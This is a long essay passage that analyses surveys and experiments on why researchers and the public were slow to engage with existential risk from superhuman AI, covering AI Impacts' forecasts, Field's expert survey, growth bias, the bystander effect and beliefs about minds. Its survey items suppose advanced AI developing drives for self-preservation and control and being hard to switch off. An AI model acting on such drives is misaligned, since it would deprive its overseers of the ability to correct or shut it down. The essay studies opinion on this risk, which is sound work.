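The figures from Grace and colleagues come from a survey that AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run four times. Each time it invited people who had recently published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. The main question is about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts asks respondents to consider whether this is feasible and to ignore whether anyone would adopt it. A machine that met this definition would be superhuman in nearly every intellectual field, and would also be better than human workers at physical jobs such as plumbing.

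| Survey | Respondents | Year when the chance of high-level machine intelligence reaches 50% | Median chance of extinction or something similarly bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | At least 5% |
| Autumn 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 5% |
| December 2024 (published September 2026) | 1,580 | 2042 | 10% |

The sample sizes come from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, and the results from Grace and colleagues, Portfolio's account of the latest survey, and AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods. Each researcher gave three pairs of a year and a probability. AI Impacts fitted a curve to each person's answers, then averaged the curves. The year in the third column is where the average curve crosses 50%, not a typical respondent's answer. In the last column, the 2016 figure comes from a question about "extremely bad" outcomes, with extinction as the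 example. The 2023 and 2024 figures come from a question about human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power.

Researchers don't seem to hold these dates very firmly. In 2023 AI Impacts asked half of them for the year by which an event would reach a given probability, and the other half for the probability that it would happen by a given year. The first group's answers implied even odds in 17 years and the second group's in 34. AI Impacts also asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same about every *task*. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the dates should be close. The pooled answers were 2116 for occupations and 2047 for tasks, and in the latest survey they were 2098 and 2042. Grace and colleagues say they can't explain the gap.

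Changes over time are easier to interpret, since AI Impacts has kept almost the same questions. The expected date moved only one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, then thirteen years earlier between 2022 and 2023. ChatGPT and its more capable successor GPT-4 came out between the last two surveys. This roughly fits the weak-evidence explanation, because researchers changed their minds when the results changed. But forecasts for particular tasks moved much less. Across 32 tasks that appeared in both surveys, the expected date moved one year earlier on average, and for 11 of them it moved later. This is partly because researchers already expected most of those tasks within a decade, so the dates could move earlier by less. Still, researchers' general outlook seems to have changed more than their opinions on specific technical problems, which we would also expect if publicity had affected them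 as it did everyone else.

The answers about risk are more surprising, because they were never close to zero. In 2016, the year Conitzer saw AI researchers laugh in support of a jab at Bostrom's talk, the median researcher in the first survey gave a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome. In their beliefs, at least, AI researchers had engaged with the danger years before the public heard much about it.

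Researchers were much slower to make existential risk a priority. Portfolio describes a separate study in which more than 4,000 AI researchers answered an open question about their main concern, and only 3% named existential risk. In AI Impacts' latest survey, 83% thought that AI making it easier to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, while 46% thought the same of powerful AI with badly chosen goals. The researchers resemble the voters who called extinction likely but ranked grocery prices first. They also disagreed about what to do. When asked what global pace of development would make them most optimistic, 34% chose a faster one, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one, although 72% wanted more safety research.

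Critics of these surveys suspect that worried researchers are more likely to answer them. The response rate was 15% in 2023 and about 10% in 2024, low enough that such a bias could be large. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys of this kind may instead contain too many people who are optimistic about what AI can do. To reduce such biases, AI Impacts described the topic in its invitation only as the future of AI progress and paid people to take part. About 95% of those who answered one question in 2023 finished the survey. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the journal version of the 2023 report, found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates.

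The best check on whether interest in the subject skewed the sample used a question about how much respondents had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. AI Impacts looked only at those who answered "very little" or "a little", meaning that the subject had come up in conversation a few times at most. These people are unlikely to have filled in the survey because of the subject, and their median estimate of the chance of extinction or something similar was 5%, the same as for the whole sample.

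Surveys that reach beyond AI researchers are smaller or harder to compare. In IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, a panel of 272 AI researchers, policy advisers and other specialists judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. But a loss of more than $100 billion counted as a catastrophe, so someone could expect several without believing in superhuman AI. The newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of extinction or permanent loss of control by 2050, and three mathematics professors put it at 60 to 80%. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that others called the risk low and the evidence very weak, and that a third group thought nobody knew enough to give a number.

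The public alarm of September 2026 doesn't seem to have made AI researchers much more pessimistic. The website Cybernews polled 103 of them in early October, and Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that just over four in ten put the chance of a catastrophe caused by AI this century at 10% or more. In AI Impacts' survey of December 2024, 51% had put the chance of extinction or something similar at 10% or more. The Cybernews sample is too small, and its question too different, to show that concern fell, but a large rise would probably be visible. Almost 70% of the researchers Cybernews polled thought that superintelligence would require a technical breakthrough.

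### Field's survey of what experts know

The other version of the unfamiliarity explanation says that AI researchers know their own subject but not the case for worrying about it. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested this directly by asking AI experts both what they knew about AI safety and what they believed. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.)

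Severin Field sent the survey to 1,090 people. Most had published papers at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. He added around 100 doctoral students, about 20 of his LinkedIn contacts, and AI safety researchers from the Cambridge fellowship that funded his work. About 10% (111 people) replied, and 87 of them reached the last third of the survey. Around two thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% worked on AI safety.

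Respondents first rated how well they knew four ideas from machine learning and four from AI safety. The safety ideas were:

- the alignment problem, which is how to make AI systems reliably pursue human values
- scalable oversight, or ways for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves
- instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with different final goals to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying in existence
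- coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal that AI should aim at what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed.

They then said how much they agreed with nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". Field took these from the most common objections in 42 earlier interviews with AI researchers.

| Idea | Knew it well or fairly well | Had never heard of it, or had only heard of it |
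|---|---|---|
| Alignment problem | 47% | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | 23% | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | 21% | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 8% | 77% |

Field writes in the abstract that only 21% of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence, but that is the share who knew it well or fairly well. Some of the others knew a little about it or had only heard the name, though ignorance was still common. Almost everyone knew the two basic machine learning terms, but about four in ten had never heard of the two harder ones, empirical risk minimisation and Markov random fields, or knew only the names.

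Experts may know an idea without knowing the term for it. Of the experts surveyed, 63% knew little or nothing about the term "instrumental convergence", but 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AI, which is a large part of what the term means. If the same people answered both questions, at least 14% accepted roughly that idea without really knowing its name.

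Field found that experts who knew AI safety ideas were more concerned about AI risk. Those who knew more about instrumental convergence tended to agree less that "catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated" (a correlation of −0.23, where 0 means no linear relationship and −1 a perfect negative one). Among experts who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% thought that we can always turn AI systems off, compared with 41% of the rest. Field concluded that scepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises.

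He was wrong to call the link strong. Squaring the correlation gives 0.05, so differences in familiarity account for about 5% of the variation in opinion. With about 90 respondents, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.42 to −0.02, which barely excludes zero. The comparison of 15% with 41% is more striking, but the 15% represents only three or four people.

The safety researchers create a further problem. All the average ratings that Field reports for them are multiples of one seventh, which suggests that only seven of them rated the statements. Those seven disagreed strongly that the risks are overstated, scoring 1.7 points lower than everyone else on a five-point scale. Suppose that they also knew about instrumental convergence well, as people in their job presumably do, and were about 2.5 points ahead of the others. Suppose, too, that among all the other experts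 familiarity had nothing to do with concern. Seven people are about 8% of those who answered, and the spread (standard deviation) of the answers was about 1.3 points for familiarity and 1.2 for opinion. The correlation in the whole sample would then be

$$\frac{0.08 \times 0.92 \times 2.5 \times (-1.7)}{1.3 \times 1.2} \approx -0.2.$$

That is nearly all of the link Field found. The calculation relies on familiarity figures estimated from his published percentages, so it doesn't prove that the link is absent among ordinary researchers. But his results could look much the same if the link were absent.

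Field warns that experts interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply. He also found that the most concerned respondents knew slightly less about machine learning than the others, which is further evidence against the claim that technical ignorance keeps people calm. In the sample, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% called those risks overstated. At least a fifth must have agreed with both statements, which suggests that they took the subject seriously but thought others exaggerated it.

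### Three readings of one correlation

Even if knowledge and worry are linked among researchers in general, either could cause the other, or both could come from a researcher's social circle. Someone whose friends talk about AI risk will pick up the vocabulary and the worry together.

Imagine 160 researchers, half of whom know the arguments.

| What produced the pattern | Know the arguments, worried | Know them, calm | Don't know them, worried | Don't know them, calm | Worried if everyone learned them |
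|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning makes people worry | 50 | 30 | 30 | 50 | 100 |
| Worried people look them up | 50 | 30 | 30 | 50 | 80 |
| A social circle supplies both | 50 | 30 | 30 | 50 | 80 |

In the first row, 80 researchers happen to take a course on AI risk. Thirty would have been worried anyway, and the course persuades another 20. In the second row, 80 researchers are already worried and 80 are calm. Fifty of the worried researchers read up on the subject, as do 30 of the calm ones. In the third row, 80 researchers belong to a circle in which three quarters know the arguments and three quarters are worried. Among the 80 outside it, only a quarter know the arguments and a quarter are worried. Within each group, people who know the arguments are no more likely to be worried than people who don't. So 45 of the 80 insiders both know the arguments and are worried, as are 5 of the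 80 outsiders.

The correlation is 0.25 in every row, slightly stronger than the one Field found. But teaching everyone the arguments would make 20 more researchers worried if learning them causes worry, and none otherwise.

Other evidence gives some support to each of the three. Field also had his respondents read one of four short texts, chosen at random, and found no significant change in their views, but a few minutes of reading does not give someone a good knowledge of a subject. Proper experiments matter more here than another survey would.

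There is good evidence that people worried about AI seek out the arguments. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on an audience at Harvard University that came to hear about AI risk. Before the event, the median attendee put the chance of extinction or severe loss of human power at between 40% and 60% if AI development continued unimpeded. The median AI researcher had given 5% on a similar question in 2023. The wording was slightly different and AI had improved in the meantime, but neither seems likely to explain a gap this large. Most of it probably reflects who chooses to attend such an event.

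Social circles also influence expert opinion. The groups that warn about existential risk from AI form a small world, as Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out, and two of the prominent researchers it quotes are married to each other. The three Nordic mathematicians who gave 60 to 80% all work at the same university, Chalmers in Gothenburg. Opinion also differs between workplaces whose staff know the technology equally well. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty counted the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks, but university researchers were more sceptical about explosive growth than researchers at the leading AI companies. Company researchers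 may have seen systems that academics hadn't. They also work with colleagues who expect rapid progress, and they often own shares whose value depends on it.

All three readings could be true of Field's seven safety researchers. They probably applied to a safety fellowship because the subject already worried them, learned more about it there, and made friends who shared their worry.

AI Impacts' larger survey casts doubt on a strong link between knowing the arguments and being concerned. Researchers who could hardly remember thinking about the subject gave the same median risk as the rest. A modest difference between the groups might not show up, because people answer such questions in round numbers and the median tends to stay at 5% until enough of them change to 10%. A large difference probably would, so ignorance of the arguments is at best a minor reason for AI researchers' calm about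 the size of the risk. It may do more to explain why so few of them worked on it, since it is hard to choose a research topic that one has barely heard of.

### What researchers think their colleagues believe

In the mid-2010s, AI researchers had a reputation for being unconcerned about disaster, even though the median researcher gave it a 5% chance. Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* collects press articles claiming that "genuine" AI researchers weren't worried about superintelligence, usually citing the same few people. The blog responded with a list of well-known researchers who had said the opposite, and with a 2014 survey by Müller and Bostrom in which the average respondent gave even odds of human-level AI by 2040. One of the listed researchers, Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, wrote that senior people who had never publicly expressed concern were "privately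 thinking that we do need to take this issue very seriously".

If many researchers were in that position, the field may have been in a state of pluralistic ignorance. Testing for this requires asking people both what they believe and what they think their colleagues believe. Grace and colleagues came close in 2023, when they asked 671 researchers how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when high-level machine intelligence would arrive. 44% said "not much", 46% "a moderate amount" and only 10% "a lot", so few of them felt isolated. But Grace and colleagues didn't ask whether they expected it sooner or later than the typical researcher, and the question was about dates, which are less embarrassing to discuss than extinction.

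*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, by Julian Michael and colleagues, surveyed researchers in language technology in the early summer of 2022, a few months before ChatGPT's release. It asked for their opinions on disputed questions and their predictions of how their colleagues would answer. The respondents split almost evenly over the importance of artificial general intelligence. About 36% thought it plausible that AI could cause a catastrophe this century on the scale of an all-out nuclear war.

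The researchers surveyed often misjudged one another's views. In particular, they greatly overestimated how many of their colleagues believed that making existing systems larger would solve real-world problems. If pluralistic ignorance had delayed engagement with superhuman AI, we would expect researchers to have thought their colleagues more sceptical of rapid progress than they were. The survey makes Russell's report more believable because it shows that researchers can badly misjudge opinion in their own field, but their clearest error was in the wrong direction to explain their silence. Most researchers in the field did not fear a catastrophe in 2022, so one who did would have misjudged her colleagues only if she thought that hardly any shared her view.

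## Experiments on how people judge growth, risk and warnings

Polls and surveys show that many people were slow to expect superhuman AI or to rank it highly, but they can't show which habits of thought were responsible. Psychologists have studied several likely habits in experiments. Most of those experiments concerned epidemics, loans or emergencies, so their results apply to AI only if people think about it in a similar way.

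### Underestimating growth

An example shows how far exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate steady percentage growth, can lead someone astray. Suppose that some measure of AI doubles every four months. Two years contain six doublings, so it ends up

$$2^6 = 64$$

times as large. Someone who sees it gain one unit in the first four months, and adds one unit for every later period, expects it to be only $1 + 6 = 7$ times as large. Her method is exactly right after four months and only a little low after eight (3 instead of 4), so at first she has little reason to doubt it.

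The psychologists Wagenaar and Sagaria ran the best-known experiment on this bias in 1975. They showed people an index for five successive years, with values such as 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148, and asked what it would be five years later. Each value is about 2.72 times the one before, so the answer is about 22,000. Ninety per cent of participants gave less than half the correct figure.

Two years later Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, described these answers with a simple model. If a series grows by a factor of $e^{b}$ each year, people continue it as if the factor were

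$$\alpha e^{\beta b}.$$

For most people, $\beta$ was about 0.2 when they saw numbers and 0.04 when they saw a graph, while $\alpha$ varied from person to person. In the series above, $b$ is 1, so someone with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$ would multiply by 1.22 each year and predict about 400. If the same person knew that a measure of AI was doubling every four months, they would expect it to grow 2.3-fold in two years, when it would actually grow 64-fold.

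Timmers and Wagenaar also found that people do much better when a series falls. They asked 35 students at Utrecht to continue series of this kind:

22,026, 8,103, 2,981, 1,097, 403.

After five years, the answer is 3, which is much easier to believe than 22,026. About a quarter of the students were roughly right, and the median student's $\beta$ rose to between 0.54 and 0.65. A chart of the falling price of a fixed amount of computing might therefore give people a better sense of its growth than a chart of the rising amount a dollar buys.

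The scale of a chart also affects how well people predict growth. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, 122 people extrapolated charts of an epidemic. They underestimated most when the chart had an ordinary scale and showed an advanced stage of the epidemic. Their predictions were near the target when the scale was logarithmic, so that each step up the axis multiplied the number of cases by the same factor. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) tested 521 people in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs* and also found that logarithmic scales reduced the error, as did knowledge of mathematics.

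*Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* reports that people extrapolate exponential growth no better when they are shown more data. This is some evidence against the view that people ignored superhuman AI because they knew too little history. Karnofsky's chart of the world economy since 5000 BC shows readers much more history, but plots it on the kind of scale that people extrapolate worst.

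### Whether the bias affects what people do

The bias also appears outside the laboratory. American surveys in the 1970s and 1980s asked people how much they would have to repay on a $1,000 purchase in twelve monthly instalments, and what interest rate that implied. Repaying $1,200 implies a rate of about 35% a year, because the borrower pays part of the loan back every month and on average owes only about half of it. Someone who overlooks this might think the rate is 20%. Stango and Zinman (2009), in *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance*, found that households with a stronger bias borrowed more and saved less, after allowing for many other differences between them. This is a correlation, and some unmeasured trait such as impatience with figures could have contributed to both the bias and the households' financial choices.

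The Covid-19 epidemic let researchers study how people judge exponential growth while it was happening. Lammers, Crusius and Gast ran three online studies of Americans in the second half of March 2020 (*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, 2020). In the first study, participants guessed the number of US cases on each of the previous five days. They underestimated the growth by 45.7% on average. They guessed too many cases for the first three days and too few for the last two, so they weren't simply playing down the epidemic.

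In the second study, a random half of the participants first read three sentences explaining that US cases were doubling every three days and that many people forget the virus spreads faster each day. They guessed more accurately and supported social distancing more than the other half did. In the third study, all participants learned the doubling time and estimated the number of cases 15 days later. A random half worked it out in three-day steps, and their final estimates were 173% higher than the others'. They also supported distancing and a lockdown more.

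If the instructions had done nothing, differences in support as large as these would have appeared only about 2% of the time in each study ($p = 0.019$ and $p = 0.024$). That is fairly good evidence that correcting the error changed opinions, though a low $p$-value doesn't mean the change was large.

Schonger and Sele (2020), in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, presented the same growth in different ways to 459 Swiss students who were not studying science or engineering. In the scenario, 974 people have a disease and cases rise by 26% a day, doubling every three days and reaching about a million after 30 days.

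| What students learned about the growth | What they had to estimate | Median answer | Correct answer | Share who underestimated growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26% a day | Cases after 30 days | 15,000 | About 1 million | 90% |
| Doubles every 3 days | Cases after 30 days | 256,000 | About 1 million | 67% |
| 26% a day | Days until 1 million cases | 30 | 30 | 42% |
| Doubles every 3 days | Days until 1 million cases | 30 | 30 | 21% |

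The median answer of 256,000 corresponds to about eight doublings instead of ten, so the error is much smaller than it looks. When Schonger and Sele asked how long the growth would take, the median student answered correctly. Students who knew that other people underestimate exponential growth still underestimated it themselves.

These results suggest that the bias may distort opinions about AI less than one might expect. Researchers often describe AI's progress in doubling times, and surveys usually ask when AI will reach some level, the kind of question the Swiss students answered best. But Schonger and Sele told the students how fast the disease was spreading, whereas someone thinking about AI has to estimate the growth rate and judge whether it will last.

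### When the bias would matter for AI

None of these growth experiments were about AI. With AI, as with productivity, the bias misleads people only if the measure they care about is exponential. Suppose AI's computing power and usefulness both start at 1. Over two years computing power grows 64-fold, but each doubling adds only one unit of usefulness, so usefulness reaches 7. A person who expected both to reach 7 would underestimate the computing power but correctly predict the usefulness.

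Expecting exponential growth to slow can be reasonable. Epidemics run out of people to infect, and many technologies follow the S-curve that Modis and Kurzweil argued about. In March 2020, daily figures showed cases doubling and few people disputed it, so a short lesson in arithmetic could change minds. Much of the disagreement about AI is over whether the doubling will continue, which arithmetic can't settle.

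The public's forecasts for AI also seem too slow for the bias to explain. The median member of the public in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey expected AI to handle 3-hour software tasks by the end of 2026, but eight-hour ones only in 2037. If AI simply kept gaining an hour and a half every eight months, the pace that the first forecast implies, it would reach eight hours after a further

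$$\frac{8-3}{1.5} \times 8 \approx 27 \text{ months},$$

or in early 2029. Timmers and Wagenaar's model, with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, gives 2031. Something else must account for the remaining years.

Lammers and colleagues cite earlier studies that found the bias even among people with more mathematical training, but Ciccione and colleagues found that mathematical knowledge reduces it. AI researchers might therefore make the same mistake as the public, but a smaller one.

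### The smoke-filled room

Yudkowsky's fire-alarm argument draws on an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. A textbook from CNM, a community college in New Mexico, describes the procedure. Participants filled in a questionnaire in a small room, either alone or with two others. After a few minutes the experimenters let white smoke in through a vent and watched through a one-way mirror as it thickened.

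According to a textbook from the educational publisher Lumen Learning, 75% of the participants who were alone reported the smoke within four minutes. By then, someone had reported it in only one of the eight groups of three (12%). Two more groups reported it later, and the other five never did, although smoke eventually filled the room.

The comparison understates the effect of company, because a group has three people who could each raise the alarm. If each of them had been as likely to report the smoke as a person alone, the chance that at least one would do so within four minutes would have been

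$$1 - 0.25^3 \approx 98\%.$$

Eight groups are very few, but a fall from 98% to 12% is far too large to be luck.

The usual interpretation is that people weren't sure what the smoke meant and concluded that it was harmless because the others sat calmly. The others were calm partly for the same reason. The online essay *Bystander Apathy* points out that the smoke might have threatened the participants themselves, so reluctance to help strangers can't be the whole explanation. It also claims that people who learn about this effect become less prone to it.

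Later work suggests that the presence of other people doesn't always have this effect. In *The unresponsive bystander*, Fischer, Greitemeyer and colleagues (2006) noted that most earlier research used emergencies that weren't dangerous or violent, and suspected that people behave differently when the danger is plain. The podcast Skeptoid quotes a study of video recordings of real public conflicts in three places. The chance that at least one bystander would step in was about 90% in each place, and it was highest where the most bystanders were present.

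That study doesn't show that each person is more willing to act in a crowd. If 20 people are watching and each has only an 11% chance of stepping in, the chance that at least one does is

$$1 - 0.89^{20} \approx 90\%.$$

So individuals can hold back while the crowd as a whole still responds.

Good, Bostrom, Yudkowsky and others warned of what they believed were signs of danger from superhuman AI, some of them decades ago, and most people who heard them did not act. Latané and Darley's experiment doesn't cover that situation, because it tested how people respond to smoke when the others in the room stay silent. A closer test would have one participant shout "fire" while another, who seems equally well informed, says that it's steam, after both have been saying so for years.

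The experiment still makes it plausible that silence spread among AI researchers who were privately worried. Surveys have also found that researchers in language technology misjudge one another's opinions. To test the idea directly, one could tell a random half of a group of AI researchers how many of their colleagues fear a catastrophe, and see whether they then speak or act differently from the other half.

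### How bad people think extinction would be

People might pay little attention to superhuman AI because they don't see why extinction is uniquely bad. The philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to think the larger difference was between peace and the first war. He thought the difference between the two wars was much larger, because only the second destroys humanity's future.

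Parfit was guessing about psychology. *Psychology of existential risk*, a conference talk (Schubert, 2018), describes how Schubert and his colleagues tested the guess by asking people to consider three outcomes much like Parfit's and compare the two differences. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) reports the results from 2,507 people in samples of the British public, the American public and British students. Participants thought that humanity should prevent extinction, but did not find it uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that left some survivors.

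Counting deaths leads to the same judgement, because in a world of eight billion, Parfit's first war kills 7.92 billion people and the second kills only 80 million more. Schubert and colleagues concluded that people focus on immediate death and suffering and give less weight to long-term consequences. More participants judged extinction uniquely bad when the victims were an animal species instead of humans. Participants also judged it uniquely bad if it meant losing a utopian future, so people can take the long term into account when prompted.

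This habit can explain why people don't rank extinction above every other disaster, but it does little to explain why they would ignore superhuman AI. Even people who don't care about later generations have reason to worry more about a machine that might kill billions than about the price of petrol.

Some people may also be slow to engage because they are indifferent to extinction. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* found that 69% of its first American sample and 70% of a Chinese sample said human extinction in the next 100 years would be bad. About 7% of those Americans and 9% of the Chinese said it would be good, and the rest said it would be neither. So as many as three people in ten may have no strong reason to care about an extinction risk from AI or anything else. But indifference alone doesn't explain why most people in 2026 still put other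 issues first, because a large majority think extinction would be bad.

Schubert and colleagues asked about catastrophes in general. People might judge extinction differently if machines replaced humanity, either because they think intelligent machines could have a valuable future of their own or because they find the idea of being replaced especially humiliating.

### An audience before and after a talk

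Studies of AI itself are closer to the question. One of them, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, compared an audience's views before and after an evening event at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author with Yudkowsky of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then spent about 35 minutes drawing out Soares's case and raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

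Kestin and Soares ran the survey themselves. About 180 people attended, and 89 answered the same questions before and after. Their average estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or a permanent loss of human power rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 left it unchanged. If rises and falls had been equally likely, the chance of 29 or more rises among the 35 changes would have been about 1 in 17,000. The share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%.

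| How much people had heard of the arguments before | Number | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

One other person had heard nothing at all. Newcomers' views changed most, as we would expect if they had been less worried because they didn't know the arguments. The fall among the experts comes from two people and could easily be chance.

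A larger problem is the lack of a control group of similar people who answered twice without hearing the talk. Spending an hour thinking about extinction might raise people's estimates whatever the speaker said, and some may have wanted to be polite to him. Forty people answered only the first survey. If people Soares failed to persuade were less likely to stay or answer again, the measured average change is too high. The survey also offered ranges instead of exact figures, so someone who moved from 59% to 61% counted as moving 20 points.

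The audience was also very unusual. Before the talk, 93% agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority, compared with only about 40% of the 273 Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. People who would never choose to attend such an event have more room to change their minds, but they may be less willing to.

The estimates people gave before the talk are the most puzzling part. If learning the arguments makes people permanently more worried, those who already knew them should have arrived with higher estimates than the newcomers. They didn't, and by the end of the evening the newcomers were more worried. The newcomers who came may already have been unusually anxious, or the effect may fade over time as people hear objections or lose interest. A third survey some months later would help decide between these explanations, and could also show whether anyone had done anything about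 the risk.

### Warnings and the limited pool of worry

A randomized test of AI warnings avoids most of these problems. Field's survey of AI experts included a small one, in which none of four short texts significantly changed opinions. But with about 110 respondents there were fewer than 30 readers for each text. The margin of error for the difference between two groups of 25 is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{2}{25}} \approx 0.55$$

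standard deviations, so Field could easily have missed a moderate effect.

Some critics argue that warnings of extinction draw attention away from damage that AI is already doing. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a *Nature* editorial that told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this claim, which they call the distraction hypothesis, in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants, and registered their plans in advance so that they couldn't choose a convenient analysis afterwards. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits.

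Hoes and Gilardi found that headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophic risks, but no less concerned about present harms. Their experiments averaged 3,600 participants each. Even if each experiment had four equal groups of 900, the margin of error for a comparison between two groups would be about 0.09 standard deviations, so they are unlikely to have missed a large drop in concern about present harms. Participants remained much more concerned about the immediate risks than about the existential ones.

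This is a useful test of the broader idea that people have a limited pool of worry, so anyone who becomes more worried about one thing must worry less about another. The idea would help to explain slow engagement with superhuman AI, since war, illness and rent might use up the whole pool. It also implies that a frightening headline about extinction would make people worry less about present AI harms or something else. Hoes and Gilardi's participants instead appear to have worried more in total, at least about AI.

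But the two worries in the experiments, that machines will destroy humanity and that AI systems are biased or unreliable, are closely related. A headline about the first also reminds people of AI in general, which could keep their concern about the second high. Hoes and Gilardi's result makes it seem less likely that more pressing troubles crowd out concern about superhuman machines, but they did not test this. An experiment would have to make people think about a trouble such as their rent and then measure their concern about superhuman machines.

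Even if there were no limit on how much people could worry, their time, money and votes would still be limited. Voters who say extinction is likely could therefore still put other issues first.

Institutions face the same constraint. A regulator that moves three of its ten AI staff to extinction risks has seven left for everything else. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, treats Hoes and Gilardi's finding as evidence that talk of extinction does not distract individuals from present harms, but leaves open whether it affects funding and regulators' attention. The review cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI have made present harms less visible.

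### Which habits have evidence from AI

The limited pool of worry is the only habit discussed here that has had a large randomized test with AI as the subject, and the results were evidence against it. The same experiments show that warnings can raise concern about AI catastrophe, which suggests that some people were less worried partly because they had seen few warnings. They don't show how long the concern lasts or whether it leads to action. The Harvard survey is consistent with this explanation, but it adds little evidence because it had no control group.

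The evidence that exponential growth bias, false calm among bystanders or a focus on immediate deaths slowed engagement with superhuman AI still comes from experiments on other topics. Exponential growth bias is the best established of these, and it probably affects some people's expectations of AI. But it can't explain the public's slowest forecasts, and it would have been harmless during the decades when AI made little progress. The bystander effect may explain researchers' silence better than the public's indifference, because researchers could see how calm their colleagues looked, while most of the public had not yet noticed any sign of danger.

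## Studies of beliefs about minds and machines

Resistance to a mechanistic view of the mind could explain slow engagement by itself, because someone who is sure that no machine can think has no reason to ask how fast AI is growing or whether other people look calm. For this explanation to work, people would have to believe that the mind is more than the physical brain, or that human thought is unique in some other way, conclude from this that machines can't match human thought, and therefore ignore the prospect of superhuman AI.

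No study appears to have tested this whole chain in the same people. Surveys and experiments address its parts separately, and good evidence for one part isn't evidence for the next. Most Americans could believe in souls without drawing any conclusion about machines, and people who expect little of machines could still fear them.

### How common dualism is

*Dualism Persists in the Science of Mind* (Demertzi, Liew and colleagues, 2009) reports two surveys. Of 250 University of Edinburgh students, in subjects ranging from divinity to computer science, 67% agreed that the mind and the brain are two separate things, and 65% that each of us has a soul separate from the body. A survey run from the University of Liège covered 1,858 people at public and scientific meetings on consciousness, more than half of them health workers. Only 42% of that group called mind and brain separate, and 40% believed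 in a separate soul. But people who go to such meetings have probably thought about the brain more than most, and about 40% of the doctors among them still considered the mind separate from the brain.

Psychiatrists are also divided on whether the mind is a product of brain activity. Moreira-Almeida and Araujo (2015) surveyed more than 600 people at a Brazilian psychiatry congress, and 53% agreed that it is while 47% disagreed.

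Most adults in the United States believe in a soul. Aleteia (2023) reports a Pew survey in which 83% said that people have a soul or spirit as well as a physical body, and Religion Unplugged's *The Afterlife Isn’t Going Away* gives 88% from another survey. Across 36 countries, a median of 64% of adults believe in life after death, according to RNS's *Beliefs in spirits, afterlife are popular across religiously diverse countries*.

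However, people who believe in a soul can also believe that the brain does the thinking. Among the Edinburgh students, belief in a soul correlated strongly with belief in survival after death (0.77) but only weakly with the view that mind and brain are separate (0.29). In the Liège survey, religious people had almost eight times the odds of non-religious people of believing in survival after death, but less than twice the odds of saying that mind and brain are separate.

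People's answers about the mind are also often inconsistent, and the Liège figures are hard to interpret. Demertzi and colleagues report that 41% disputed that the mind is fundamentally physical, but then write that a majority did. The majority is more likely to be correct, because 55% of the doctors and 64% of the other health workers disputed it. If 41% is really the share who agreed, then 59% thought the mind isn't physical, while only 42% thought it separate from the brain, so at least 17% must have thought it neither physical nor separate.

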